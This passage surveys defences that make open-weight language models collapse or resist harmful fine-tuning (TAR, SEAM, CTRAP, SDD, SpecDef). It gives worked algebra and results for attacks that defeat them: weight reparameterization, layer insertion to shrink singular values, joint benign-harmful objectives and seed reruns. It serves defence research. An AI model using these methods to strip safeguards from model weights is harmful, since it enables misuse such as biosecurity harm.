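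That last step is the doubtful one, because making coffee instructions less likely in reply to a question about murder doesn't necessarily make them less likely in reply to a question about coffee. Chen and colleagues support the step with a theorem, but it applies to a much simplified model and shows only that general ability falls for some values of the quantities involved. The theorem also assumes that extending a straight line from the original model through the fine-tuned one leads to a model that is nearly perfect at the attacker's task.

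The SDD experiments are more encouraging. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful data after applying SDD lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 47.0% to 29.3%, and its score on a set of elementary science questions from 33.0% to 13.8%. Harmless fine-tuning slightly improved both scores. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, none of the SDD model's answers received the worst harm rating, compared with 80% for the unprotected model. SDD worked less well on the version of Llama-2-7B that had not been trained for chat, where 18.1% of answers received that rating. The main results omit the unprotected model's general scores after the same harmful fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how much of the drop in scores SDD caused.

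### What each method takes for granted

The table lists the attack each developer had in mind when preparing the model, but the researchers tested their defences against a wider range of attacks.

| | TAR | SEAM | CTRAP | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The released parameters | The released parameters | The company's own parameters | The released parameters |
| Loss function | Prediction error on hazardous text | Prediction error on harmful answers | Prediction error on harmful answers | Any loss that favours harmful answers over the model's own |
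| Data | Text from a known field, sometimes with harmless text | 4,000 harmful pairs | 5,000 harmful pairs | 8,000 harmful prompts |
| Optimizer | AdamW at two learning rates | Steps that follow the plain gradient | One plain gradient step | Not specified |
| Number of steps | Up to 64 | Not specified | 1 | Not specified |

TAR, SEAM and CTRAP calculate gradients with respect to the numbers in the model's file, which act as coordinates. Reparameterization keeps the model's answers the same but changes these coordinates, which changes the gradients and possibly the angle between g_a and g_b. The developer therefore assumes that the attacker starts from the same model and keeps its parameterization.

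The loss function matters because the damage in SEAM comes from following g_a alone. An attacker who cares about the model's general ability has reason to include that ability in the objective, and the steps then no longer follow g_a alone. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks of this kind, including ones that mixed harmful and benign data, and report that SEAM withstood them.

The assumption about data looks safer. SEAM worked fairly well against unfamiliar categories of harm, and TAR resisted attacks that used a separate collection of biology texts. Harmful requests on different subjects probably have enough in common to produce similar gradients.

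Optimizers are harder to assess. Adam uses a separate step size for each parameter, so it does not move exactly along the gradient, and SEAM's cosine term deals only with the gradient. SEAM nevertheless worked against AdamW, which suggests that it can tolerate some deviation. Developers can widen the margin on the number of attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer simulations gave longer protection, but each extra step increases the compute needed to train the defence.

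All four methods assume that the attacker will train the model. A defence that acts through gradient steps does nothing if the attacker never takes one. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues report a successful attack that edits the weights directly, without any training.

### What the researchers say and what they leave unsaid

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the parameters and can choose any learning rate and optimizer, and they note that this attacker is stronger than those considered in earlier papers. They say that their threat model covers "typical harmful fine-tuning attacks" and several adaptive ones, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They leave to future work any attack that optimizes for a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. This is a large exception, because the attacker wants a model that performs the harmful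 task and keeps its abilities. They also note that nobody has yet tested SEAM on very large models.

Tamirisa and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning by an attacker who can't afford a significant share of the cost of training the original model. They exclude attacks that rely on clever prompts. Chen and colleagues have the broadest threat model of the four, since they let the attacker use any data and any loss function. But their main experiments test only ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples.

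The assumption about coordinates is the one left implicit. None of the four threat models covers the possibility that an attacker rewrites the parameters before training. Tamirisa and colleagues come closest, because they allow the attacker to modify the weights directly, but every attack they tested was a form of fine-tuning. SEAM also relies on the unstated assumption that the two gradients remain opposed once the attacker has moved away from the released parameters.

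These assumptions can be combined into one counterpart to D(x) = I(x), that *the attacker's update resembles the simulated update*. An update is the whole change that training makes to the parameters. None of the four papers uses this formulation, which is an analogy made here. It fits SDD least well because Chen and colleagues simulate nothing, but they too have an attack in mind, in which harmful answers displace the model's original ones.

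The analogy is useful because in both cases the defender examines one thing while the attacker uses another. The developer of a self-destructing model makes one kind of training ruin the model, but whoever holds the weights may use a different kind. Adding more guards to self-checking code did not help when they all read the same clean copy, and opposing two gradients more exactly may help just as little if the attacker follows neither.

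Once an attacker can make D(x) differ from I(x), the guards detect nothing, but a self-destructing model can still resist an attack that only partly resembles the simulated ones. TAR and SEAM both withstood many attacks that their designers had not simulated, so an attacker has to do more than change a setting or two. However, separating D(x) from I(x) took a modified operating system, whereas the weight holder can change any part of the update by editing their own training code.

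Tests of SEAM with different optimizers, learning rates, adapters and categories of harm show that the resemblance doesn't have to be close. In all of them, though, the attacker started with the exact weights the developer released.

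## Does rewriting the weights in an equivalent form remove the collapse?

Before training begins, an attacker can replace the released weights with one of many other sets that produce exactly the same answer to every prompt. Training from the new weights could still go very differently, because gradients depend on the values of the weights themselves.

### One function, many sets of weights

A tiny network shows why. It multiplies its input by w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (a rectifier), and then multiplies by w₂. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Changing the weights to w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1.5 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because doubling w₁ cancels halving w₂. The same holds for any positive factor, so infinitely many pairs of weights give the same outputs.

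Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, applied this to whole layers, multiplying every weight in one layer by a positive number α and dividing every weight in the next by α. They were examining a popular theory that trained networks cope well with new data when training ends in a flat region, where the curvature is low. They showed that rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily high without changing any prediction, so low curvature can't by itself explain why a network works well.

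The gradient changes too. Suppose the right answer for an input of 1 is 8, and the loss is the square of the error.

| | w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 | w₁ = 4, w₂ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Loss | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient for w₁ and w₂ | −12 and −8 | −6 and −16 |
| Curvature for w₁ and w₂ | 18 and 8 | 4.5 and 32 |
| Output after one step at a learning rate of 0.01 | 6.53 | 6.74 |

Doubling w₁ halves its gradient and quarters its curvature, while halving w₂ doubles its gradient and quadruples its curvature. The two networks therefore compute different functions after a gradient step, even though they computed the same function before it.

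*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that researchers often discussed how rescaling changes the curvature but rarely how it changes the gradient. It also claims that rescaling can give a gradient any size and direction. This is too strong, because multiplying a gradient entry by a positive factor can't change its sign, so training still moves each weight the same way, but by a different amount.

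Engineers already rewrite networks in equivalent forms to make training easier. Weight normalization, for example, stores the length of a set of weights separately from its direction. Dinh and colleagues cite earlier work that sped up training by moving a network to an equivalent setting with better-behaved curvature.

### Pulling two gradients apart

SEAM's cosine term measures the angle between the harmful and benign gradients in the coordinates of the released weights, and rewriting those weights in an equivalent form can change the angle. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

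Suppose the harmful gradient g_a is (3, 1) and the benign gradient g_b is (−3, 1). Their dot product is −8 and both have a length of √10, so their cosine similarity is −0.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step against g_a lowers the harmful loss by about 0.10 and raises the benign loss by about 0.08. The rise in benign loss comes entirely from w₁, because the gradients have opposite signs there and the same sign in w₂.

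The attacker now rescales w₁ so that its gradient shrinks threefold. The gradients become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. A step at the same learning rate lowers the harmful loss by about 0.02 and barely changes the benign loss. Five such steps would lower the harmful loss as much as the original step did, with little of the damage to the benign loss if the gradients changed slowly. In a network where w₁ and w₂ are in consecutive layers, the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues with α = √3 also makes the cosine similarity 0, because it divides the gradient for w₁ by about 1.73 and multiplies the one for w₂ by the same amount.

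Rescaling is equivalent to choosing separate learning rates for the original weights. Here the attacker gives w₁ a learning rate nine times smaller than w₂'s, because the rescaled weight's gradient is three times smaller and a change of one unit in that weight changes w₁ by only a third of a unit. Reparameterization therefore overlaps with the choice of optimizer, which developers have tested.

Adam's first step, for instance, moves both weights by the same distance, regardless of the size of the gradient. In the two-weight example, this would raise the benign loss by half as much as it lowered the harmful loss, compared with four-fifths for plain gradient descent. SEAM held up against AdamW, which is therefore some evidence that it can survive a change of scale. But Adam doesn't use the benign loss to set its step sizes. An attacker could choose the scales to make the two gradients perpendicular,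 and the tests that Wang and colleagues report don't include this.

### Opposition that survives every rescaling

There is one case where rewriting can't help the attacker. Suppose g_a is exactly opposed to g_b, so that g_a = −c g_b for some positive number c. Any invertible linear change of parameters can be written θ = Aη, where θ stands for the old parameters, η for the new ones and A for an invertible matrix. By the formula that Dinh and colleagues give, the change turns each gradient g into Aᵀg, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The new harmful gradient is then

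Aᵀg_a = Aᵀ(−c g_b) = −c (Aᵀg_b)

which is still exactly opposed to the new benign gradient. With g_a = (3, 1) and g_b = (−6, −2), for example, shrinking the first entry threefold gives (1, 1) and (−2, −2), and the cosine similarity is −1 before and after.

When the gradients are exactly opposed, every small change to the model that lowers the harmful loss also raises the benign loss. Different coordinates only describe the same small changes in another way, so they can't provide one that lowers the harmful loss without raising the benign loss.

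A linear change to the weights can put two gradients at a right angle unless they lie on one line, as exactly opposite gradients do. This helps the attacker less the closer the developer got the cosine similarity to −1. Gradients of (100, 1) and (−100, 1) have a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the attacker would have to shrink the first entry a hundredfold to bring the similarity to 0. A step at the same learning rate would then lower the harmful loss by about 1/5,000 as much as before. The attacker can raise the learning rate to compensate, but only until the curvature makes training unstable.

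Real networks also restrict which rescalings preserve the function. If the attacker can only rescale whole layers, the new dot product is the sum of the layers' dot products, each multiplied by a positive number. When the gradients oppose each other in every layer, this sum stays negative whatever the multipliers are. When they oppose each other overall but agree in one layer, the attacker can increase that layer's multiplier to raise the sum. SEAM's loss uses a single cosine for the whole model, so it does not require the gradients to oppose each other in every layer. Rewritings that mix the weights within a layer would give the attacker further options.

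This analysis covers a single step. If an attacker removed the opposition at the start, it might return 20 steps later, and the attacker would have to rewrite the model again. The algebra shows that the released coordinates are a weakness in SEAM's reasoning, but experiments would have to show whether an attacker can exploit it through a full attack.

### Curvature and the speed of training

The most detailed work on rewriting weights, as both a defence and an attack, concerns training speed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats a defence as a way to increase the number of training steps an attacker needs. It excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or distil one.

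They consider three ways of slowing training down. A developer could look for a point that gradient descent can't escape, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find, and a little random noise lets training escape them. The developer could put more distance between the released weights and harmful ones, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature, which forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate.

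The standard formulas for the number of steps use a number L that is at least as large as the highest curvature in any direction. In Rosati and colleagues' formula for plain gradient descent, the number of steps grows with the square of L. For Nesterov's method, the fastest possible using gradients alone on a bowl-shaped loss, it grows with the square root of L. If L increases a hundredfold, the formulas therefore give 10,000 times as many steps for plain gradient descent and ten times as many for Nesterov's method.

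These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but they don't prove that a particular attack needs that many. Instability is the stronger argument for the defence, because a learning rate that is too high for the curvature makes the loss grow.

### A defence built from rewriting

Rosati and colleagues control curvature through the *singular values* of the weight matrices, which are the amounts by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. They prove a lower bound on a network's curvature that is proportional to the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. In very small networks, raising that value from 1 to 5,000 raised the average measured curvature from about 1.5 to about 3,500.

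The SpecDef defence multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number, then inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to scale the result back down. It needs the extra layers because most language models use smoother activation functions than the rectifier, so the next ordinary layer can't cancel the change exactly.

The one-parameter model from the introduction to gradient descent shows the effect. It had an input of 2, a right answer of 6 and a weight of 1, and its curvature was 8. If we replace the weight with two weights multiplied together, v = 1,000 and c = 0.001, the output is still 2, but the curvature for c is 8 million. A learning rate of 0.05, which worked well with the single weight, now moves c to about 800 and the output to about 1.6 million. The highest stable learning rate falls from 0.25 to 0.00000025.

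If an attacker used that tiny rate, c would train well, but the billions of ordinary weights trained at the same rate would hardly move. In a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so rounding can erase very small changes. Rosati and colleagues aim to put the attacker in a position where higher rates break the model and lower ones have no effect.

In their main tests, they applied SpecDef to five layers of Llama-3.1-8B after another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, retraining restored the knowledge in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. They counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Before any attack, even a multiplier of a billion changed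 scores on general tests by no more than about one percentage point.

SpecDef also worked against Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three optimizers that account for the shape of the loss, although Muon needed a larger multiplier. The defense depends heavily on the size of the multiplier. On GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, a multiplier of 10,000 made all the attacks diverge. A multiplier of 1,000 instead sped up the slowest attack from 580 steps to about 16, though at least one of the runs also diverged. A modest increase in curvature makes gradients larger, which helps the attacker as long as training remains stable.

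A SpecDef model breaks when trained on any data, harmful or not, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. SEAM, by contrast, lets honest users fine-tune their copies. With SpecDef, a developer would lose much of the benefit of releasing open weights for others to adapt.

The change is also easy to undo, because the inserted layer sits directly beside the altered one and multiplying the two matrices gives back the original. Rosati and colleagues concede this and do not try to hide the change, because they later prove that hiding it would provide only limited protection.

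### Why only the weights can do this

Rosati and colleagues prove that, in an ordinary network, only the weight matrices give a developer *unbounded* control over the curvature, meaning the power to push it above any chosen number. Any method of raising the curvature that the attacker can't reverse by rewriting weights would therefore have a limit.

A network's curvature comes from products of inputs, the slopes of the functions between layers, and weights. The inputs have a maximum size because image pixels fall within a fixed range and a language model has a fixed list of word fragments. The functions between layers have slopes of at most about 1, and those slopes don't change quickly. If the inputs contribute a factor of at most 10 and the slopes a factor of at most 1, together they contribute at most a factor of 10, whichever inputs and functions the developer chooses, while the weights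 can contribute a factor of any size.

Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to modern networks with attention and normalization layers, and that any exception would need a very unusual design. Their argument does not rule out a smaller, fixed increase in curvature from some other source. That increase would have to be large enough to stop training, since one that is too small can speed training up, as the weaker version of SpecDef did.

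### Taking the k-th root

The attack reverses the defence with the same kind of rewriting. If a matrix stretches its input by a factor of a million in some direction, the attacker can replace that matrix with two that each stretch by a factor of a thousand, or three that each stretch by a factor of a hundred. The output stays the same, but no single matrix has a very large singular value any more.

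Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value in an n-layer network from M to M^(1/k) by inserting at most (k − 1) × n extra layers, even if the defender has altered the network. In the proof, the largest singular values of the new matrices must multiply to at least M, so the attacker minimizes the largest of them by making them all equal.

The scaling favours the attacker. Suppose training works again once no singular value is above 100. If the defender chose M = 10⁶, the attacker needs k = 3. If the defender squares M to 10¹², which takes almost no effort, the attacker needs k = 6. The model's size grows in proportion to k, and k grows only with the logarithm of M.

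The theorem is about the largest singular value of any one matrix, but curvature also depends on how several matrices in a row act together. Two matrices that each stretch a vector up to a thousandfold can together stretch it a millionfold. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that training will recover, so experiments have to show whether it does.

Rosati and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with SpecDef applied to a single layer. The table gives the k-th root of the defender's multiplier and the model's final accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. They counted an attack as successful if accuracy reached about 60%.

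| Layers added by the attacker | Multiplier 10⁵ | Multiplier 10⁶ | Multiplier 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 (16%) | 1,000,000 (15%) | 1,000,000,000 (18%) |
| 1 | 316 (62%) | 1,000 (21%) | 31,623 (17%) |
| 2 | 46 (61%) | 100 (60%) | 1,000 (17%) |
| 3 | 18 (61%) | 32 (61%) | 178 (61%) |

The results fit the theorem closely. Every attack failed when the root was 1,000 or more and succeeded when it was 316 or less. With a multiplier of 10⁶, adding one layer reduces the root to 10³, and the attack still failed. Adding a second layer reduces it to 10², and the attack succeeded. Successful attacks took 30 to 130 steps, compared with 30 to 80 for the model without SpecDef.

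### What the attack costs

SpecDef is easy to attack when it protects only one layer, so Rosati and colleagues also applied it to every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model. SpecDef alone enlarged the model from 360 million parameters to 876 million. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large as this protected one. A multiplier of a million required one about six times as large, and ten million required one about ten times as large.

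These factors are higher than in the single-layer tests, which is a practical effect of the gap in the theorem. When a defender alters many layers, even moderate singular values multiply as a signal passes through the network, so the attacker has to reduce each of them further.

In the paper's one set of absolute figures, the model grew to 4.99 billion parameters, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues report the memory and parameter figures for the tenfold case, but they fit the sixfold case better, since 4.99 billion is about 5.7 times 876 million and memory also grew 5.7 times. The attacker's model was about 14 times as large as the original, which had 360 million parameters.

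If an 8-billion-parameter model grew by the same factor, the attacker would have to fine-tune one with roughly 110 billion parameters. This would put the attack beyond a hobbyist with a single graphics card. But fine-tuning a model that size for a hundred steps still takes far less compute than pretraining it, which requires many thousands of steps. Rosati and colleagues conclude that raising the curvature can deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to build weapons.

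The attack therefore comes close to breaking the whole class of defences that work by raising curvature. In principle it works on any of them, and it keeps the model's abilities. But it takes much more work than the memory split, and an attacker has to repeat it for each model.

### How earlier defences fared

Rosati and colleagues also attacked ten existing defences, using ordinary fine-tuning at up to five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. They trained each model on biosecurity questions and tested it on others from the same set. The table shows how many training steps it took to exceed 60% on the test questions for some of the defences. RepNoise turns the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise, while ELM and GradDiff are methods for removing knowledge.

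| Defence | Score before attack (%) | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not reached in 510 (55.8%) | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached in 510 (46.8%) | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | Not reached in 510 (44.4%) | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached in 510 (30.7%) | 66 |

TAR looks almost unbreakable at the lowest learning rate, but it lasted 66 steps at the highest. Even a model originally trained on data filtered to remove hazardous text passed 60% in about 126 steps. Results on refusals were similar. A RepNoise model gave harmful answers to only 9.8% of questions after 2,597 steps at the lowest rate, but to more than 60% after about 63 steps at the highest.

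TAR did much worse here than Tamirisa and colleagues reported, probably in part because of the test. Training on questions from the same set teaches a model how to answer that kind of question, which is why the undefended model also improved, from 48.2% to over 60%. Still, changing only the learning rate was enough for the attacker to get the defended models to learn almost as much as the undefended one.

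In an appendix to their paper, Rosati and colleagues examine why these methods slowed training at all. They suspect that the defences make the loss unusually flat in the directions that harmful training would take, so the attacker's steps have little effect unless they are large. High curvature wasn't the reason, since the weight matrices had nearly the same singular values as in the original model, and none had one above about 15.

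Rewriting the weights to increase the curvature slightly should undo that, and mostly it did. At a learning rate where RMU, RepNoise and five other defences had all resisted for 510 steps, six of the seven now passed 60% after 23 to 196 steps. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51%, and at least one of its runs diverged. The researchers saw the same effect by accident when they added a weak version of SpecDef to a RepNoise model as extra protection. The model gave 70.5% harmful answers after about 40 steps, instead of 9.8% after 2,597.

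This is the clearest evidence that an equivalent rewriting can defeat a defence that wasn't designed to account for it. The evidence is limited, though, because the same rewriting also made the undefended model train five times faster. Its effect was much like that of a higher learning rate, which beat these defences without any rewriting.

### Whether the results cover SEAM, CTRAP and SDD

Rosati and colleagues did not test SEAM, CTRAP or SDD. They don't cite SDD, and they mention SEAM and CTRAP only in a list of newer methods that they left out. They say they left these out because the developers had released no models to test and many of the papers were unpublished preprints that they found after submitting their own.

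Rosati and colleagues add that the papers on these methods all show harmful fine-tuning defeating the defence. This is too harsh on SEAM, because the few attacks that met its designers' criterion for success still left the model far less harmful than an undefended copy. Rosati and colleagues were also reluctant to rely on their own reconstructions of other people's defences, but Wang and colleagues have published their code for SEAM.

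The proof doesn't cover SEAM, CTRAP or SDD either. It applies to defences that keep a model's function the same and raise its curvature without limit, for every kind of training data. These three methods are ordinary training procedures that change the model's function, and they aim to make harmful training destructive while leaving harmless training unaffected. The paper's main text makes the broader claim that the attack works against any method that maximizes the time needed for unsafe training. The appendix is more cautious, and says of the earlier defences it examines that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

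The attack that worked on the earlier defences might even backfire against SEAM. Slightly higher curvature acts much like a higher learning rate, and SEAM is most destructive at high learning rates. An attacker would need a rewriting that changed the angle between the harmful and benign gradients, rather than one that only sped up training. Rosati and colleagues did not try this.

CTRAP looks more vulnerable to rescaling if its weights leak. Yi and colleagues place a broken model one simulated gradient step away from the released one. In the example with gradients of (3, 1) and (−3, 1), an ordinary step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the two weights by −0.03 and −0.01. After the rescaling, the same step changes the original weights by about −0.003 and −0.01, so it moves the model in a different direction and could miss the broken one. But the region of broken models may be wide enough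 to include the results of both steps, and customers can't rewrite the weights if a company fine-tunes CTRAP models for them.

SDD depends least on how the weights are written, because a harmful answer has to displace other answers in any equivalent form. Its argument also assumes that this displacement makes the model's writing worse in general. That step is doubtful and depends on how tasks share parameters, so rewriting the parameters could weaken or strengthen the link.

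## Does the collapse survive other objectives, or attacks without training?

A weight holder can also leave the released parameters as they are and change the attack instead. The smallest change is to run the expected attack with other settings or for more steps. A bigger one is to train for a different objective, and the biggest is to attack without training.

### Repeating the attack with other settings

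Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined whether two safeguards, TAR and RepNoise, survived fine-tuning as well as their designers claimed. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues recount in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), small changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions, such as different training software, another prompt format or a new random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the order of the examples. None of these changes requires insight into the defence. Qi and colleagues cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods as they stood.

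Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance to long attacks depends on the order of the examples. They traced part of the problem to a software library that replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. They also found that the data meant to keep the model useful contained a lot of the material they wanted it to forget.

RepNoise's success depends even more on chance. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that the defence withstood three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed in the first pass with another. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for three seeds under the same attack. An attacker can rerun the training and keep the most harmful result, so the 44.4 matters more than the average.

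In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built this freedom to retry into their tests. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched 40 settings and kept the one with the highest harmfulness on StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer complies and how useful it is. A setting counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

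That last rule keeps the search from selecting a model that has lost its general ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers maximized harmfulness alone. With the rule, a model that collapsed under every harmful setting would be rated safe.

At least one attack raised each of the 21 models' harmfulness above 0.74 while preserving its ability. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most resistant of these, defended with TAR, had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR had cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

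Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. One was SDD, the defence built on unrelated answers. After malicious attacks, two of the models defended with SDD had average harmfulness within 0.04 of their undefended versions. The attacker could therefore get harmful answers without the collapse that Chen and colleagues had measured. Hossain and colleagues reimplemented SDD with default settings on newer models, so a more careful version might do better. They did not test SEAM or CTRAP.

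Tuning a defence against a particular attack can help. A tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, with few steps and only 2% harmful data. But no tuned defence brought harmfulness below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They argue that each defence protects the model only near its released parameters, or along a short simulated attack, and that nothing keeps the model there once someone else trains it. They applied six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, to four models and attacked each at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs trained a LoRA adapter for 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples.

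All 72 runs made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by 0.372 on average. A rise alone is weak evidence that an attack succeeded, since the smallest was only 0.022. The Llama-3.1-8B results are stronger evidence, because at the highest learning rate the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

CTRAP did not produce much of a collapse. On Zephyr-7B, another open-weight chat model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the highest learning rate, while accuracy on general questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. The attacker would lose some general accuracy but still have a working model. But CTRAP was designed for settings with control over training, which this test removed.

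VAA produced one of the clearest collapses, even though it is meant to preserve refusals rather than destroy the model. On Qwen3-8B, VAA's accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before ending at 0.241. VAA also kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended Zephyr started with an accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the original. Each run used a single seed, so small differences between the defences don't mean much.

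SEAM ought to behave differently, because every harmful step is supposed to do more damage. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM, but Wang and colleagues ran their own long attacks at two very low learning rates, and longer training triggered the collapse instead of removing it. After 2,500 steps, the model still worked and its harmfulness was between 6% and 10%. After 50,000 steps, its zero-shot score was about 25% and its harmfulness was zero at both rates.

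SEAM did much worse in an outside test. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuned a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got harmful answers to 73.4% of prompts, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. TAR reduced the figure to 50.4%. Most of the SEAM model's harmful answers were probably coherent, because an automatic judge would rarely classify strings of commas as harmful.

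This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, in which no attack on a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B pushed harmfulness above 16%. The two teams prepared their models separately and measured harmfulness differently. Either SEAM is sensitive to how a developer applies it, or its original tests missed a fairly ordinary attack. Both possibilities would be a problem for a developer who can release a model only once.

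### When an attacker can improve both losses

An attacker who wants to keep the model capable can replace the harmful loss, L_a, with

L_a + μL_b

where L_b is the benign loss and μ is how much weight it gets. Mixing ordinary examples into the harmful data has much the same effect. The attacker then follows g_a + μg_b instead of g_a.

In the earlier example with g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (−4, −3), an ordinary harmful step lowered the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raised the benign loss by about 0.24. If μ is 1, the combined gradient is (−1, 1), and a step at the same learning rate of 0.01 lowers both losses by about 0.01. The attacker then reduces the harmful loss 25 times more slowly, but no longer raises the benign loss.

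The weight has to fall within a narrow range for this to work. For a small step with learning rate η, the losses change as follows:

- The harmful loss changes by −η(‖g_a‖² + μ g_a · g_b).
- The benign loss changes by −η(g_a · g_b + μ‖g_b‖²).

In the example, the expressions in brackets are 25 − 24μ and −24 + 25μ. Both are positive only when μ is between 0.96 and about 1.04. The attack still damages the model's general ability if μ is smaller, and it raises the harmful loss, which makes the model safer, if μ is larger.

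The range shrinks to a single point when the gradients are exactly opposed. At that point the combined gradient is zero and training stops. As with rescaling, no small step will lower both losses, a condition called Pareto stationarity. If the gradients are only partly opposed, some small step always lowers both losses.

When the two gradients have the same length, the combined step reduces each loss at 1 + cos(g_a, g_b) times the speed of an ordinary harmful step. At the cosine similarity of −0.9998 in the earlier rescaling example, the attack would be 5,000 times slower, which might be enough protection in practice if the gradients stayed that closely opposed. Wang and colleagues show that SEAM's gradients are more than 90 degrees apart in a two-dimensional projection, which is much weaker than showing that they are exactly opposed in the full model.

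### SEAM against mixed objectives

Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to test both ways of protecting general ability. They mixed different amounts of harmful data into ordinary instructions and, separately, trained on harmful data with a benign term added to the loss. The table shows the largest harmful share and the largest benign weight they tried.

| Training | Undefended: harmfulness (%) | Undefended: zero-shot (%) | SEAM: harmfulness (%) | SEAM: zero-shot (%) |
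|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 5.0 | 51.2 | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| Mixed data, 20% harmful | 76.6 | 51.5 | 9.5 | 50.8 |
| Harmful data only | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Harmful data with a benign term | 65.7 | 52.9 | 9.4 | 44.6 |

When 20% of the training data was harmful, the undefended model became almost as harmful as it did when all of it was, while the SEAM model's harmfulness stayed below 10%. The SEAM model stayed harmless through refusals rather than collapse. Wang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of ability as the harmful share increases, but the zero-shot scores stay between 50.7% and 52.6% for every mixture.

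The benign term moved both scores in the attacker's favour. Harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4%, and the zero-shot score recovered by about two percentage points. Both tests end just below the 10% at which Wang and colleagues would count the model as compromised, so it would be useful to know what happens next.

A more serious problem is that both tests used a fairly weak attack. At that learning rate, SEAM's refusals had mostly held even without the cosine term, so the tests provide little evidence about the collapse. Wang and colleagues would have to repeat them with a strong attack, under which the refusals alone had failed, to find out whether a joint objective avoids the collapse. They would also need to try more balanced mixtures, since the benign part was always much larger or much smaller than the harmful part.

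Their other adaptive tests did trigger the collapse:

- **Noise in the gradient.** Under the stronger attack, harmfulness never exceeded 1.8%, and the zero-shot score stayed around 25%.
- **Reversing the trap.** An attacker who tried to make the two gradients agree again collapsed the model sooner than an ordinary attacker did.
- **Freezing the middle layers.** This softened the collapse, with a zero-shot score of 37.3% instead of 25.8% in one strong attack, but harmfulness stayed below 7%.

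Wang and colleagues take the noise test as evidence that the collapse doesn't depend on following the harmful gradient exactly. That seems right for random errors. But in a model with billions of parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to both the harmful and benign gradients, so noise does very little to protect general ability. An attacker who adds the benign loss shifts the step in the direction that would protect it.

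### Reward instead of imitation

All the attacks so far give the model harmful answers to imitate. *Reinforcement learning* needs only prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

One common method compares each answer's score, R, with the average for its group:

advantage = (R − average score) / standard deviation

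Suppose a model gives four answers to a harmful prompt. Three refuse and score 0, and one complies and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for the compliant answer and about −0.58 for each refusal. Training shifts probability from the refusals to the compliant answer.

This differs more from the attack that SEAM or CTRAP simulates, because the gradient comes from sentences the model already tends to write rather than from a fixed set of harmful answers. Many versions also penalize the model for moving too far from its original word probabilities, which acts somewhat like the benign term in a joint objective.

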